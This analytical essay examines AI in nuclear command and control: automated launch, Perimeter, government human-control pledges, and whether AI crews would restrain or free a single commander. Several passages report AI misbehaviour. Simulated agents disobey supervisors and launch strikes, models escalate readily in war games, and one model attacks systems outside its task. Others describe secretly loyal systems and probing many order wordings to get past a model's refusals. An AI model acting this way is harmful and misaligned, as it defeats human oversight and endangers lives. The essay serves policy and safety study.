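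Better software would not remove the need for someone to doubt a warning of attack. Suppose a system examines 10,000 suspicious signals a year and mistakes a harmless one for an attack one time in 10,000. It will raise about one false alarm a year. If the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 a year, about 999 of every 1,000 alarms will be false. Even if AI made a tenth as many mistakes, about 99 in every 100 alarms would still be false. AI also learns from examples, and there have been few nuclear crises. Yet officers may find a better machine harder to doubt, because they will have seen it be right thousands of times. Researchers call excessive trust in a computer's output automation bias.

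Advice still comes mostly from people, including the planners and lawyers who prepare the US president's book of options. In *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 ChinaTalk interview, Pranay Vaddi, a former head of arms control policy at the National Security Council, suggests that AI could recommend options during a nuclear war. For instance, it might identify a target that an earlier strike had already destroyed.

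Vaddi's suggestion is a possibility, not an official plan. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" as the Pentagon adopts AI. The Pentagon's priorities are military planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and it has used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran. Tools that work well in these areas could later spread to nuclear planning.

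Faster planning could weaken a restraint on the president. It currently takes time to draw up and review a large strike that isn't in the book of preplanned options. AI that drafted the plan in minutes would remove much of that delay, though the lawyers could still insist on reading it.

AI might also give bad advice. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear and AI policy in the US government, says in the same interview that AI resorts to nuclear weapons in war games much more readily than people do. Su and colleagues cite similar results for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These results are weak evidence of how an AI adviser would behave in a real crisis. Vaddi says designers sometimes set up a game so that players will use nuclear weapons, and McGuire thinks the results may change as models improve.

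John Shanahan, the general who first led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, worries more about the picture of events that leaders receive. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) quotes his warning that AI that merges many sources of data "may create false confidence" in the result. A president's human advisers might all rely on that same picture, so their agreement would add little assurance.

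### Sending, checking and carrying out an order

Machines encrypt and carry launch orders, but people at a command center still prepare them, and two officers in a launch center still compare the codes. AI's clearest current use in this part of the system is cybersecurity, which Scharre and Depp mention as an area of progress. McGuire would go much further. He says "AI has to be throughout our NC3 complex," but he also says the first decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with the president. His position seems to leave room for AI to authenticate an order and pass it on.

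An ordinary computer could have compared two sets of characters and then launched the missiles decades ago. Vaddi says much the same about feeding a war plan into a computer: "We could have done that a while ago, really, without AI." The officers are still in their bunkers because the government wanted people there, so a change in policy would matter more for this job than progress in AI.

After launch, a missile's own computer guides it to its target. Vaddi says no US nuclear delivery system can yet act autonomously after a general order, but he can imagine one doing so in perhaps 30 years. In that scenario, a president might approve the destruction of an enemy's nuclear forces, and autonomous weapons already in the region would then search for mobile launchers without a further order for each.

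Russia is reportedly developing Poseidon, an autonomous underwater vehicle with a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that no autonomous nuclear weapon system was thought to be in operation. General Sergei Karakaev, who commands Russia's land-based missile forces, said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". His forces were introducing AI to automate some routine operations, but he said they had not "fully studied and worked out" the technology. That objection could disappear as the technology improves.

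Some Americans have proposed automating the decision itself. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) quotes a 2019 article by Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who argued that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". They feared that new weapons such as hypersonic missiles would leave leaders too little time to retaliate. McGuire replies that the United States has planned extensively for the loss of its leaders, so taking people out of the decision would add a large risk for a small benefit.

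### Guarding, maintenance and screening

AI has attracted much less attention in securing and maintaining weapons. Motion detectors already monitor storage areas, and missiles already send status reports to launch centers, but people still have to visit the silos for repairs and code changes. Better diagnostic software could reduce the number of visits without changing the rule that two people must be present for critical work.

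In screening, automated checks of criminal and financial records supply much of the information for continuous vetting, but a certifying official still makes the judgment. AI could look for subtler warning signs in the same records, but most of the people it flagged would probably be harmless because dangerous people are rare, the same problem as in missile warning. Suppose one certified person in 1,000 is dangerous, and the software flags 90 percent of dangerous people and 1 percent of the rest. Only about one in 12 of the people it flags would be dangerous. An official would have to investigate all 12 or remove 11 harmless people along with the dangerous one.

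### Smaller crews before AI

The largest cut in launch staff came in the 1960s and did not involve AI. An Atlas F missile had five crew members on duty, and a Titan II had four. Minuteman used solid fuel, which needed far less attention than the liquid fuel in those missiles. Two officers could control ten Minuteman missiles remotely from one underground center, which meant 95 percent fewer crew members per missile than Titan II. The Air Force kept a check on each crew by requiring a vote from a second center.

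Plans for Sentinel, the missile that will replace Minuteman III, have called for 24 launch centers instead of the present 45. If each still had two officers, the number on duty would fall again, from 90 to 48, and each center would control nearly 19 silos instead of ten. These plans could change, since the Pentagon in 2024 ordered the Air Force to restructure the program after its costs rose sharply. Congress has continued to protect nuclear modernization but doubts the Pentagon's ability to carry it out, according to FAS's *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*.

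Whether having fewer officers would make refusal more or less effective depends on how many centers can launch a given missile. Suppose each of the three missile bases had eight Sentinel centers, any two of which could launch all the missiles there. If each officer independently had a 30 percent chance of refusing, the officers would stop a launch 4 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent in today's squadrons of five centers. If the Air Force instead divided the centers into groups of four, the figure would be 33 percent with the same 48 officers.

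### Perimeter

The Soviet Union went further toward automatic launch than any other state is known to have gone. Its Perimeter system, often called "Dead Hand", was meant to ensure retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. Schwartz and Horowitz describe the first four of these steps, and other accounts supply the last:

1. Someone in authority switches the system on, presumably during a crisis.
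2. Sensors that measure radiation, ground shock and air pressure look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they detect one, the system checks whether it still has a communications link to the leadership.
4. If the link is dead, the system treats the leaders as dead too, and transfers launch authority to a junior official on duty in a protected bunker.
5. The duty crew can then launch command rockets, which fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

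Requiring both a nuclear explosion and a lost communications link reduces the risk of a false alarm, because communications can fail without a war, as Gorbachev's did at Foros in 1991. But if a nuclear explosion had also occurred, perhaps by accident, the lost link could have transferred authority even though the leaders were alive.

Perimeter automated the transfer of launch authority but left the launch itself to junior officers. It removed the need for a living leader, whereas replacing launch crews with AI would keep the leader in command and remove the officers. Perimeter's crew may have had little freedom to refuse. With the leadership silent and evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, they would have had nobody to ask and good reason to believe that the war had begun.

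Vaddi and McGuire speak of Perimeter as if Russia still has it. McGuire thinks Russia automated because its leaders didn't trust their people to use the weapons, especially after an attack on the leadership. He contrasts this with the United States, where officials are confident that crews would follow a president's order. Distrust can't be the whole explanation, since the Soviet designers left a crew in the bunker. Still, his argument implies that a government has more reason to automate if it expects its crews to refuse. US planners have some interest in crew refusals too, because Strategic Command's reliability measure counts them as faults.

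### Would an automated threat work better?

A leader might also want automated launch because it makes threats more believable. Carrying out a nuclear threat against another nuclear power could be suicidal, so an enemy may assume the leader is bluffing. A machine would not hold back for that reason unless someone had programmed it to. Switching it on would be like throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken, because the leader would give up the ability to back down.

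Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments with members of the public and legislators in Britain. Respondents imagined that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. They then read that he had explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one version of the threat, people kept control of the launch. In the other, AI would launch automatically when Russia's warning systems detected NATO's missiles or aircraft. Each member of the public read one version, while legislators read both.

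The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the public. Those who read the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read the other explicit threat. They were also more inclined to give in: 20 percent strongly opposed defying Putin, compared with 10.9 percent of the other group. But they also put the chance of accidental nuclear use about 13 points higher.

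The wording in that experiment was strong. Respondents learned that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. In February 2024 Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the experiment on about 1,060 people without that sentence. The automated threat was still more credible, but the difference in willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

The third experiment, in October 2024, surveyed 117 members of Parliament. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent whether or not the launch was automated, and saw no significant difference in the risk of an accident. Yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat, though the difference was only 0.18 on a seven-point scale. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the legislators may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, or may have thought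 backing down would be easier to justify.

The legislators' answers are the most relevant, because legislators are closer to real decisions, and those answers give a leader only a modest reason to automate. Respondents were also told that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order and, in the automated version, that the system was on, whereas a real leader would have to convince his enemies of that. Schwartz and Horowitz don't recommend automated launch, and they call the incentives for it "somewhat limited" given the legislators' answers on credibility.

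The experiments compared a leader's decision with a machine's and did not cover the officers in between, so they can't show whether a threat would become more believable if the leader kept the decision and machines replaced only the crews. It might, if the enemy had been counting on those crews to refuse.

### What governments have promised

Governments usually describe their limits on AI in nuclear forces as keeping a "human in the loop", meaning a person must make or approve the decision to use a nuclear weapon. The table draws on the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a collection of official statements reviewed in July 2026. The "treaty reports" are national reports for the 2026 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The last column is an assessment of whether a government could keep its promise if one leader decided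 and machines did everything else.

| Source | Wording | Legal force | Kept if only the leader is human? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defense act for fiscal 2025 | AI should not undermine the requirement for "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Statement of policy in a statute | Probably not |
| US treaty report, May 2026 | "a human 'in the loop'" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Government policy | Probably not |
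| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Matching statements, no treaty | Yes |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | "human beings take the ultimate responsibility" and relevant weapons stay "under human control to prevent unauthorized actions" | Government policy | Probably |
| Russian treaty report, 2026 (unofficial translation) | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Government policy | Probably |
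| British AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Government policy | Yes |
| Britain, France and the US, August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions | Joint paper for a treaty conference | Probably not |

France noted the 2022 commitment again in its own treaty report. India told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that nuclear decisions "will remain under human control", and Pakistan has said it supports the same principle. In October 2025, Su and colleagues had listed Russia and India among the states without a clear official position, so the principle has since spread.

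The US statute has the strongest wording but limited legal force. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an unofficial copy of the text, shows that the section combines a "sense of Congress", which is an opinion, with a statement of policy. The policy is that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the validation of communications from command authorities. The section sets no penalty and does not define "positive human actions". It also doesn't require a person to validate those communications, so officials could let software authenticate orders if they judged it sound.

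The Biden-Xi statement is even weaker. Vaddi, who was in government at the time, calls it a win to get the same sentence into both countries' accounts of a meeting, but adds, "I wouldn't call it an agreement." The sentence covers only the decision, so a president who decided alone and had software authenticate the order and launch the weapons would still be keeping "human control over the decision".

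The British strategy would allow the same arrangement under a prime minister. China's wording is broader because it covers control of the weapons and is meant to prevent unauthorized actions, but one leader with a secure link to the missiles could plausibly claim to satisfy it. Russia's report adds "strict oversight" by the highest military and political leadership, which suggests more than one person but does not require them to agree. Such oversight also fits poorly with Perimeter, which would transfer authority to a junior official once those leaders were gone.

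The American, British and French promises about "informing and executing" decisions offer more protection, because they call for a human at the warning and launch stages too. Vaddi thinks the statute's phrase "positive human actions" similarly suggests that a commander further down the chain of command, as well as the president, must act before a weapon is used.

Under the Defense Department's 2012 definition, a human is in the loop if a weapon needs an operator to select and authorize specific targets. A single officer who confirmed the president's order for every missile in the force could meet that standard. None of the promises in the table sets a minimum number of people, requires them to work in pairs, or gives them a right to refuse. In the United States, the two-person rule and the missile voting rules do require several people, but these are military regulations that the Defense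 Department and the Air Force can rewrite.

Other critics have different objections to the promises. Daryl Kimball, the executive director of the Arms Control Association, calls the principle necessary but "woefully insufficient", given how quickly AI is developing. Some officials from states without nuclear weapons fear that the principle could make a human decision to use such weapons seem legitimate. According to Su and colleagues, such objections led the United States to leave the principle out of a 2023 declaration on military AI for which it wanted wide support.

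Congress has considered firmer rules. Bills introduced in 2023 would have forbidden spending federal money on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system, but they did not become law. According to LawAI, the fiscal 2026 defense act contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI, including one for a committee of senior Pentagon officials to set policy on advanced systems. A Senate panel had approved further rules by July 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A bill summary by PolicyRisk describes a ban on using AI to decide a nuclear launch. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging lawmakers to put safeguards in the fiscal 2027 defense act.

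A ban on AI deciding to launch would be stronger than a statement of policy. It would rule out an uncrewed American version of Perimeter and stop a president from handing his decision to a machine. But if the ban covered only the decision, as the summary suggests, a president could still decide to launch himself and have machines carry it out.

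## Would AI crews free a single commander?

If a president still decided on a strike himself, having machines instead of human crews carry it out would give him more freedom only if those crews restrain him now. The worry that AI could remove such restraints comes from Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, which argues that AI could let one person seize a country without help from soldiers or officials. The report is about armies and governments, and only part of its argument applies to nuclear forces.

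### The argument about coups

The argument has five steps:

1. Force needs people. Even a dictator relies on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society.
2. Those people sometimes refuse. Reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders has been "a crucial check on power" throughout history.
3. AI that outperforms the best human experts, together with robots and drones, could do their work.
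4. Leaders could have this AI built to put their own orders first. A head of state is often the formal head of the armed forces, which gives him a respectable reason to ask, and a war scare would leave little time for scrutiny.
5. A leader with such a force could break the law without having to persuade anyone.

Nuclear forces also need people, but very few to launch a weapon. A coup takes enough troops to hold a capital, whereas four officers can launch a squadron's missiles. Machines would therefore have to replace fewer people and do simpler work. Forethought assumes AI far more capable than any that existed in early 2025 because a robot soldier has to do everything a human soldier does, but automating a launch crew's work never required advanced AI.

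Refusal works differently in a coup than in a nuclear launch. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that US military personnel are strongly loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too, so a president could expect little help from them in a coup. A soldier told to surround the legislature can see what he is taking part in, but a missile crew sees only a code and can't tell from it why the launch was ordered.

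Soldiers in a coup can also wait to see what others do. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that troops mostly want to end up on the winning side because they don't want to fight their own army. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that they have already won. A launch crew has no time to wait, and whether a strike goes ahead doesn't depend on who seems to be winning.

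A small obedient force may be enough for either a coup or a missile launch. Davidson told AXRP that a plotter might need only 10 percent of an automated army if the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Machines in two of a Minuteman squadron's five launch centers could supply the two votes needed to launch even if all six remaining officers refused, unless those officers inhibited the launch. If each officer had a 30 percent chance of refusing, automating just one center would reduce the officers' chance of stopping a launch from 20 percent to 7 percent. Instead replacing one officer in every pair with a machine that always voted to launch would reduce it to 3 percent.

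Designing machines to obey one person would be legally easier in a nuclear force than in the coup scenario. Forethought imagines robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear guidance on which comes first. A US president already has sole authority over nuclear weapons, so a machine that carried out an authentic presidential order would face that conflict only if the order violated the laws of war. People in the military have a legal duty to refuse such an order, but Davidson thinks current law might allow robots that simply follow the commander in chief. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect a race between the United States and China to encourage automated nuclear decisions, and doubt that every nuclear power would keep its pledges.

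The last step changes most, because in a coup a leader seizes power he does not lawfully have, while a president who orders a reckless strike already has the power to give the order. AI crews would therefore remove only whatever practical resistance he now faces.

### Testing each job

The table compares five jobs against the four conditions a subordinate must meet to restrain a commander. It describes US practice, but the custodian's row also covers countries that store warheads separately from their missiles.

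| Job | Can block an order? | Knows enough? | Has time? | Hard to bypass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch crew | Only its own vote | No | Minutes at most | No |
| Command-center staff | Yes, unless another center takes over | Mostly | Yes, if no attack is under way | Partly |
| Senior commander | Perhaps | Yes | Yes, if no attack is under way | Partly, since the president can dismiss him |
| Warhead custodian | Yes, for warheads in storage | Partly | Often hours or days | Yes, unless other weapons are ready |
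| Maintainer | Not once a weapon is ready | Rarely | Plenty, but before the order | Yes over months, no on the day |

Replacing launch crews with AI would only slightly weaken the check on an ordered strike, but it could weaken the check on unauthorized use much more. If five launch centers ran identical software, one flaw or break-in could make them all vote to launch. To be safer than ten officers who each had a 1-in-100 chance of turning the key without an order, the software would need less than about a one-in-ten-million chance of such a failure. Machines don't get drunk or hold grudges, so they might meet that standard, but it would be very hard to prove that they did.

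The command center matters far more to a president who wants to strike, because its staff can judge an order and delay it. If each person there had an even chance of refusing an unprovoked strike, cutting the staff from three to one would lower the chance of stopping it from 88 percent to 50 percent. Yet part of their work, putting the order into a standard format and sending it, is among the easiest in the system to automate. Software could also miss a forged or coerced order that an experienced officer would find odd.

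AI that planned strikes would weaken the head of Strategic Command even if a human still held the post, because the president would depend less on the command's staff. Fewer people would also witness the president's plans. Forethought points out that government employees can expose a leader's plans as well as refuse to carry them out. If human staff spent days preparing a first strike, people in many offices would see the plan, and any of them could warn the defense secretary or a member of Congress.

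Custodians come closest to meeting all four conditions. When warheads are in storage, a custodian has to hand them over, which takes long enough for him to hear the news and object. An automated store that released warheads when it received a valid code would remove this chance to stall an ordered strike. It would also weaken the protection against unauthorized use that comes from having different people control warheads and missiles. Neither loss affects weapons already on alert, and a president with hundreds of those could order a strike without the stored warheads.

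A maintainer can't stop a missile that is ready to fire. If all the maintainers stayed home, the force would decay, but only over months. Replacing them with machines would therefore remove almost no restraint on a sudden order. It might reduce the risk of unauthorized use, because fewer people would have physical access to the weapons, provided that nobody could take over the machines.

### Would much be lost?

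For the most part, missile crews already obey launch orders almost automatically, so replacing them with AI would probably remove little restraint on a commander. This argument is much weaker for the command center. People can also restrain a leader without refusing an order, because he may decide not to give one if he expects questions or a leak. Nobody can measure how often that happens. Informal safeguards, such as James Schlesinger's reported instruction in 1974, also need officers to follow them.

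Another objection is that nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing power at home. A president can't use a missile to arrest his opponents or occupy the legislature, so a would-be dictator has far more to fear from ordinary soldiers refusing orders than from launch crews refusing them. This is a good reason not to treat automated launch crews as a large step toward a coup. But a reckless strike abroad could kill millions without any change of government.

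An automated army could also make it harder to take nuclear weapons away from a president. If the vice president lawfully took over, officers would have to recognize him as commander and stop obeying his predecessor. Human officers could work out who was in charge from the Constitution and the news, but a machine would need somebody to cancel the old president's codes. If the old president controlled the people or software that did this, he might keep control of the weapons after losing office.

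Skeptics can also argue that leaders will still need technicians and AI engineers, though how long they will need them is disputed. Forethought cites an estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to run and that this could fall below $1 after mass production, but it adds that robots need significant technical progress to match people at every task. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many people now expect this within a decade, though skeptics think procurement and production will slow the effects.

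The date may matter less than when these workers can act, because an engineer's last chance to refuse to build or repair a launch system may come years before the order he would have objected to. His refusal is also only a check if he is hard to replace. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) lists news reports from March 2026 that the AI company Anthropic had sued to block a Pentagon blacklisting over its restrictions on the use of its AI. The paper proposes a framework for "model replaceability" and state control. A government that can easily swap one company's model for another's can get around a company that refuses, much as a president can replace a defense secretary.

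### Could the machines refuse?

Designers could try to build AI crews that refuse unlawful orders. Such a crew could receive warning data that human officers lack and analyze it in seconds, so it might at least recognize when no attack was under way. It would still have to judge whether a strike was necessary and proportionate, a question on which experienced generals and lawyers disagree. Anyone who could falsify its data could also mislead it.

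Developers can train AI to refuse requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's Astra model refused 91.5 percent of test requests for forbidden hacking help that were worded to get around its safeguards, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI decided what to forbid. It made Astra refuse more requests from accounts it considers risky and planned to give a small group of chosen testers access for advanced cybersecurity work. A government that controlled a launch system could likewise write an exception for its own leader.

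OpenAI also tested whether models would attack computers outside their assigned task. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. Progress of this kind would help prevent unauthorized use, but it wouldn't make a machine more likely to refuse the president, because his order defines what the machine is authorized to do.

AI can also disobey by launching when told not to. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites a 2025 study of 12 models in which simulated agents disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. The models included GPT-4o and o1, which are now old, and a simulation is weak evidence about a real launch system. Still, a designer who let a machine refuse an order to launch would have to make sure it could not also refuse an order to hold fire.

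A leader could test wordings of an unlawful order on a machine in a way that he couldn't on an officer. If each wording had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, the rate at which Astra failed to refuse forbidden requests in OpenAI's tests, eight attempts would give slightly better than even odds that at least one would work. Real attempts would not be independent, and the tests did not involve launch orders. But the leader's staff could try thousands of versions on a private copy and use the one that worked. Forethought warns that military leaders could also use AI to write justifications that other AI systems would accept.

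Ordinary testing might remove the refusals anyway, since Strategic Command's reliability measure counts them as faults. Human officers know when an exercise is not real, but testers could put a machine through a convincing simulated war and, if it refused, retrain it until it complied.

Somebody also has to write the AI's instructions, and Forethought finds problems with every way of settling unclear cases. If the AI follows the author's intentions, these may include some that nobody else can see. If it predicts how a committee would rule, the committee gains the power to take over. If it interprets the text for itself, it may act on a loophole that nobody foresaw. Forethought's main advice is to search for as many unclear cases as possible before deploying the system.

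Copies of one model are a single check, however many launch centers they run, because they would probably all obey or all refuse when given the same order and data. A refusal would therefore be far more effective than one by human officers, since it could stop all nine squadrons at once. But one software change could make every copy obey, and there is no equivalent way to change the minds of 90 officers at once.

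Outsiders could not easily confirm whether AI crews would obey or refuse a commander acting alone. Fujimoto and Benz compare this problem with one under a nuclear treaty, where inspectors had to distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside and did so by measuring neutrons. No comparable instrument can show what an AI system will do. The problem is worst with secret loyalty, where someone has built a system to obey a person outside the chain of command while appearing normal in tests. Such a system would create a risk of unauthorized use that no human crew poses on the same scale.

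### Consent without labor

People now consent to a launch by carrying out part of it. If machines did that work, the law or the weapon's design could still require human consent. One method is to split a code among n holders so that any k of them, but no fewer, can rebuild it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard technique in 1979.

In a three-of-five scheme, the designer hides the code in a curve. Suppose the code is 7. The designer chooses a parabola that has the value 7 at x = 0, such as:

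f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x²

The five holders receive the curve's values at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Only one parabola passes through any three of these points, so any three holders can find the curve and read off its value at zero. For the first three holders the calculation is:

f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3) = 36 − 63 + 34 = 7

Two holders can't work out the code, because for every possible code there is a parabola that passes through both their points. Real systems use very large numbers and work with remainders after division by a prime, so that two holders learn nothing about the code from their shares.

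The president's own code would also have to remain necessary. Otherwise, a rule meant to restrain the president would let three officials launch without his authorization.

The table shows how such rules perform once the president has given his order. It assumes that each holder independently has a 10 percent chance of approving a needless strike and a 10 percent chance of failing to approve a justified one. In the last column, each holder has a 50 percent chance of being dead or out of reach after an attack, and everyone who can be reached approves.

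| Approval needed | Needless strike goes ahead | Justified strike fails | Retaliation fails after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Both of two | 1% | 19% | 75% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% | 50% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% | 97% |
| Three of nine | 5% | 0.0003% | 9% |

Requiring approval from three of five holders guards better against a needless strike than requiring two of two, and is far less likely to block a justified one. However, an attack could disable the system by killing the holders. Adding holders reduces that risk but makes a needless strike easier to approve. A state could instead require the extra approval only for first use, but this raises the same dispute as the proposals for a second signature, over who decides whether an attack has begun.

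The figures assume that the five holders decide independently. If the president appoints all of them and they all see the same AI-generated picture of events, three approvals may provide little more protection than one. The holders would also need enough time, their own access to warning data, and a secure way to talk to one another.

Other weaknesses are practical. Whoever creates and splits the code knows all of it, unless the process prevents anyone from seeing it. A rebuilt code must work only once. The lock should also be in the weapon itself and need the code to open. If software only checked a list of approvals, somebody could reprogram it to skip the check.

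Forethought suggests similar rules for robot armies. Several senior officials would have to approve orders to large groups of autonomous weapons, with more approvals needed for larger changes to their objectives, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders. Alternatively, lower-ranking officers could each control a small group, so that a general could command a large force only through them. A court could not rule during a missile attack, but it might have time to consider a first strike planned over several days. If each squadron's machines needed a human officer's consent, the arrangement would be something like the present one, and the officer would still lack information.

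The report also recommends buying military AI from several independent suppliers. Suppose a launch required votes from two different suppliers' software, and each product had a one-in-1,000 chance of containing a secret loyalty. If those risks were independent, the chance that both products were loyal to the same person and would launch for him would be less than one in a million. Most of this protection would disappear if both suppliers had used the same company's AI to write their code. Using two suppliers also wouldn't prevent a strike under a valid order, since both products would obey it.

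### Two-person rules at AI companies

If AI ran the launch centers, people who could alter it would have access similar to that of today's technicians and code handlers. Some AI companies already use two-person authorization, though for commercial models and mainly to prevent theft.

In July 2023 Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* proposed that nobody have standing access to critical systems. An employee who needed access would ask a coworker to grant it for a limited time and would give a reason. According to the post, large technology companies already worked this way.

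Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes such a system in use for access to model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. An employee must identify himself with a physical security key and justify the request, and a second person must approve it at the time. The permission then expires automatically. The company added the system as one of more than 100 new controls when it released its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025.

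This resembles the military's two-person rule, but the second person approves access and does not have to stay and watch. Under its security standard, the company also promises protection only from employees without access to systems that handle the weights, and not from the insiders who matter most, the "sophisticated" ones who have such access or can request it. A critic's post, *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, disputes whether the company met its own commitments, partly over what the company meant by insiders. The two-party rule may still stop some of the excluded people, but the company does not claim that its defenses as a whole would stop them.

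OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* describes a rule that more than one person must approve a change before it enters the code that OpenAI deploys. The company also says that research sometimes requires exceptions, and that other controls compensate for them.

Published accounts suggest that screening is less developed. Anthropic's partial list of controls includes no counterpart to the military's certifying officials or their continuing evaluation of the people they certify. OpenAI has had an insider risk team to keep model weights and other secrets from leaking. Zafar's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* relays a report by The Information that the company dismissed some of the team's members.

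These rules address theft and tampering, not a commander's lawful orders, because none of them limits what a customer orders a model to do. Forethought wants companies to go further and design security that holds even against their own top executives. It suggests dividing development among separate teams and recording a digital fingerprint of the finished model in several places, so that a later check would show whether the weights had changed. A launch center could use the same check to confirm that it is running the approved model.

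### Who could repeal the rules?

A rule restrains a commander only if he can't easily remove it. The table lists who could change each one in the United States.

| Rule | Who could end it | What would slow them |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person teams and launch votes | The Defense Department and the Air Force, presumably on the president's order | New regulations and changes to launch equipment |
| A second signature required by presidential order | The same president or the next one | Very little |
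| Approval by several officials, required by law | Congress, or a court that found it unconstitutional | Votes in both chambers, or a lawsuit |
| A split code built into the weapons | Whoever controls the codes and locks | Visits to every missile |
| Several independent suppliers | The Defense Department, unless a law requires them | Contracts and the time needed to replace software |
| An AI crew's instructions to refuse | Whoever can update the model | Any rule that several people must approve updates |
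| Two-party access at an AI company | The company | Its published commitments |

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* says the company may remove or adjust these protections if it concludes that Claude Opus 4 does not need them.

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on his way to seizing power. But a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms by itself, and officials who would lose a say in decisions have a reason to resist. Some leaders who would misuse power if they had it might also be unwilling to spend months dismantling rules to get it.

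In a nuclear crisis, a safeguard needs to last only as long as the crisis. A president who wanted to strike the same day could cancel his own order requiring a second signature, but could not get a law through Congress or refit hundreds of missiles in time. An AI crew's instructions would be easier to change than a law or the missiles, because one update could reach every launch center within hours. Requiring several people to approve each update would therefore be as important as requiring them to approve a launch.
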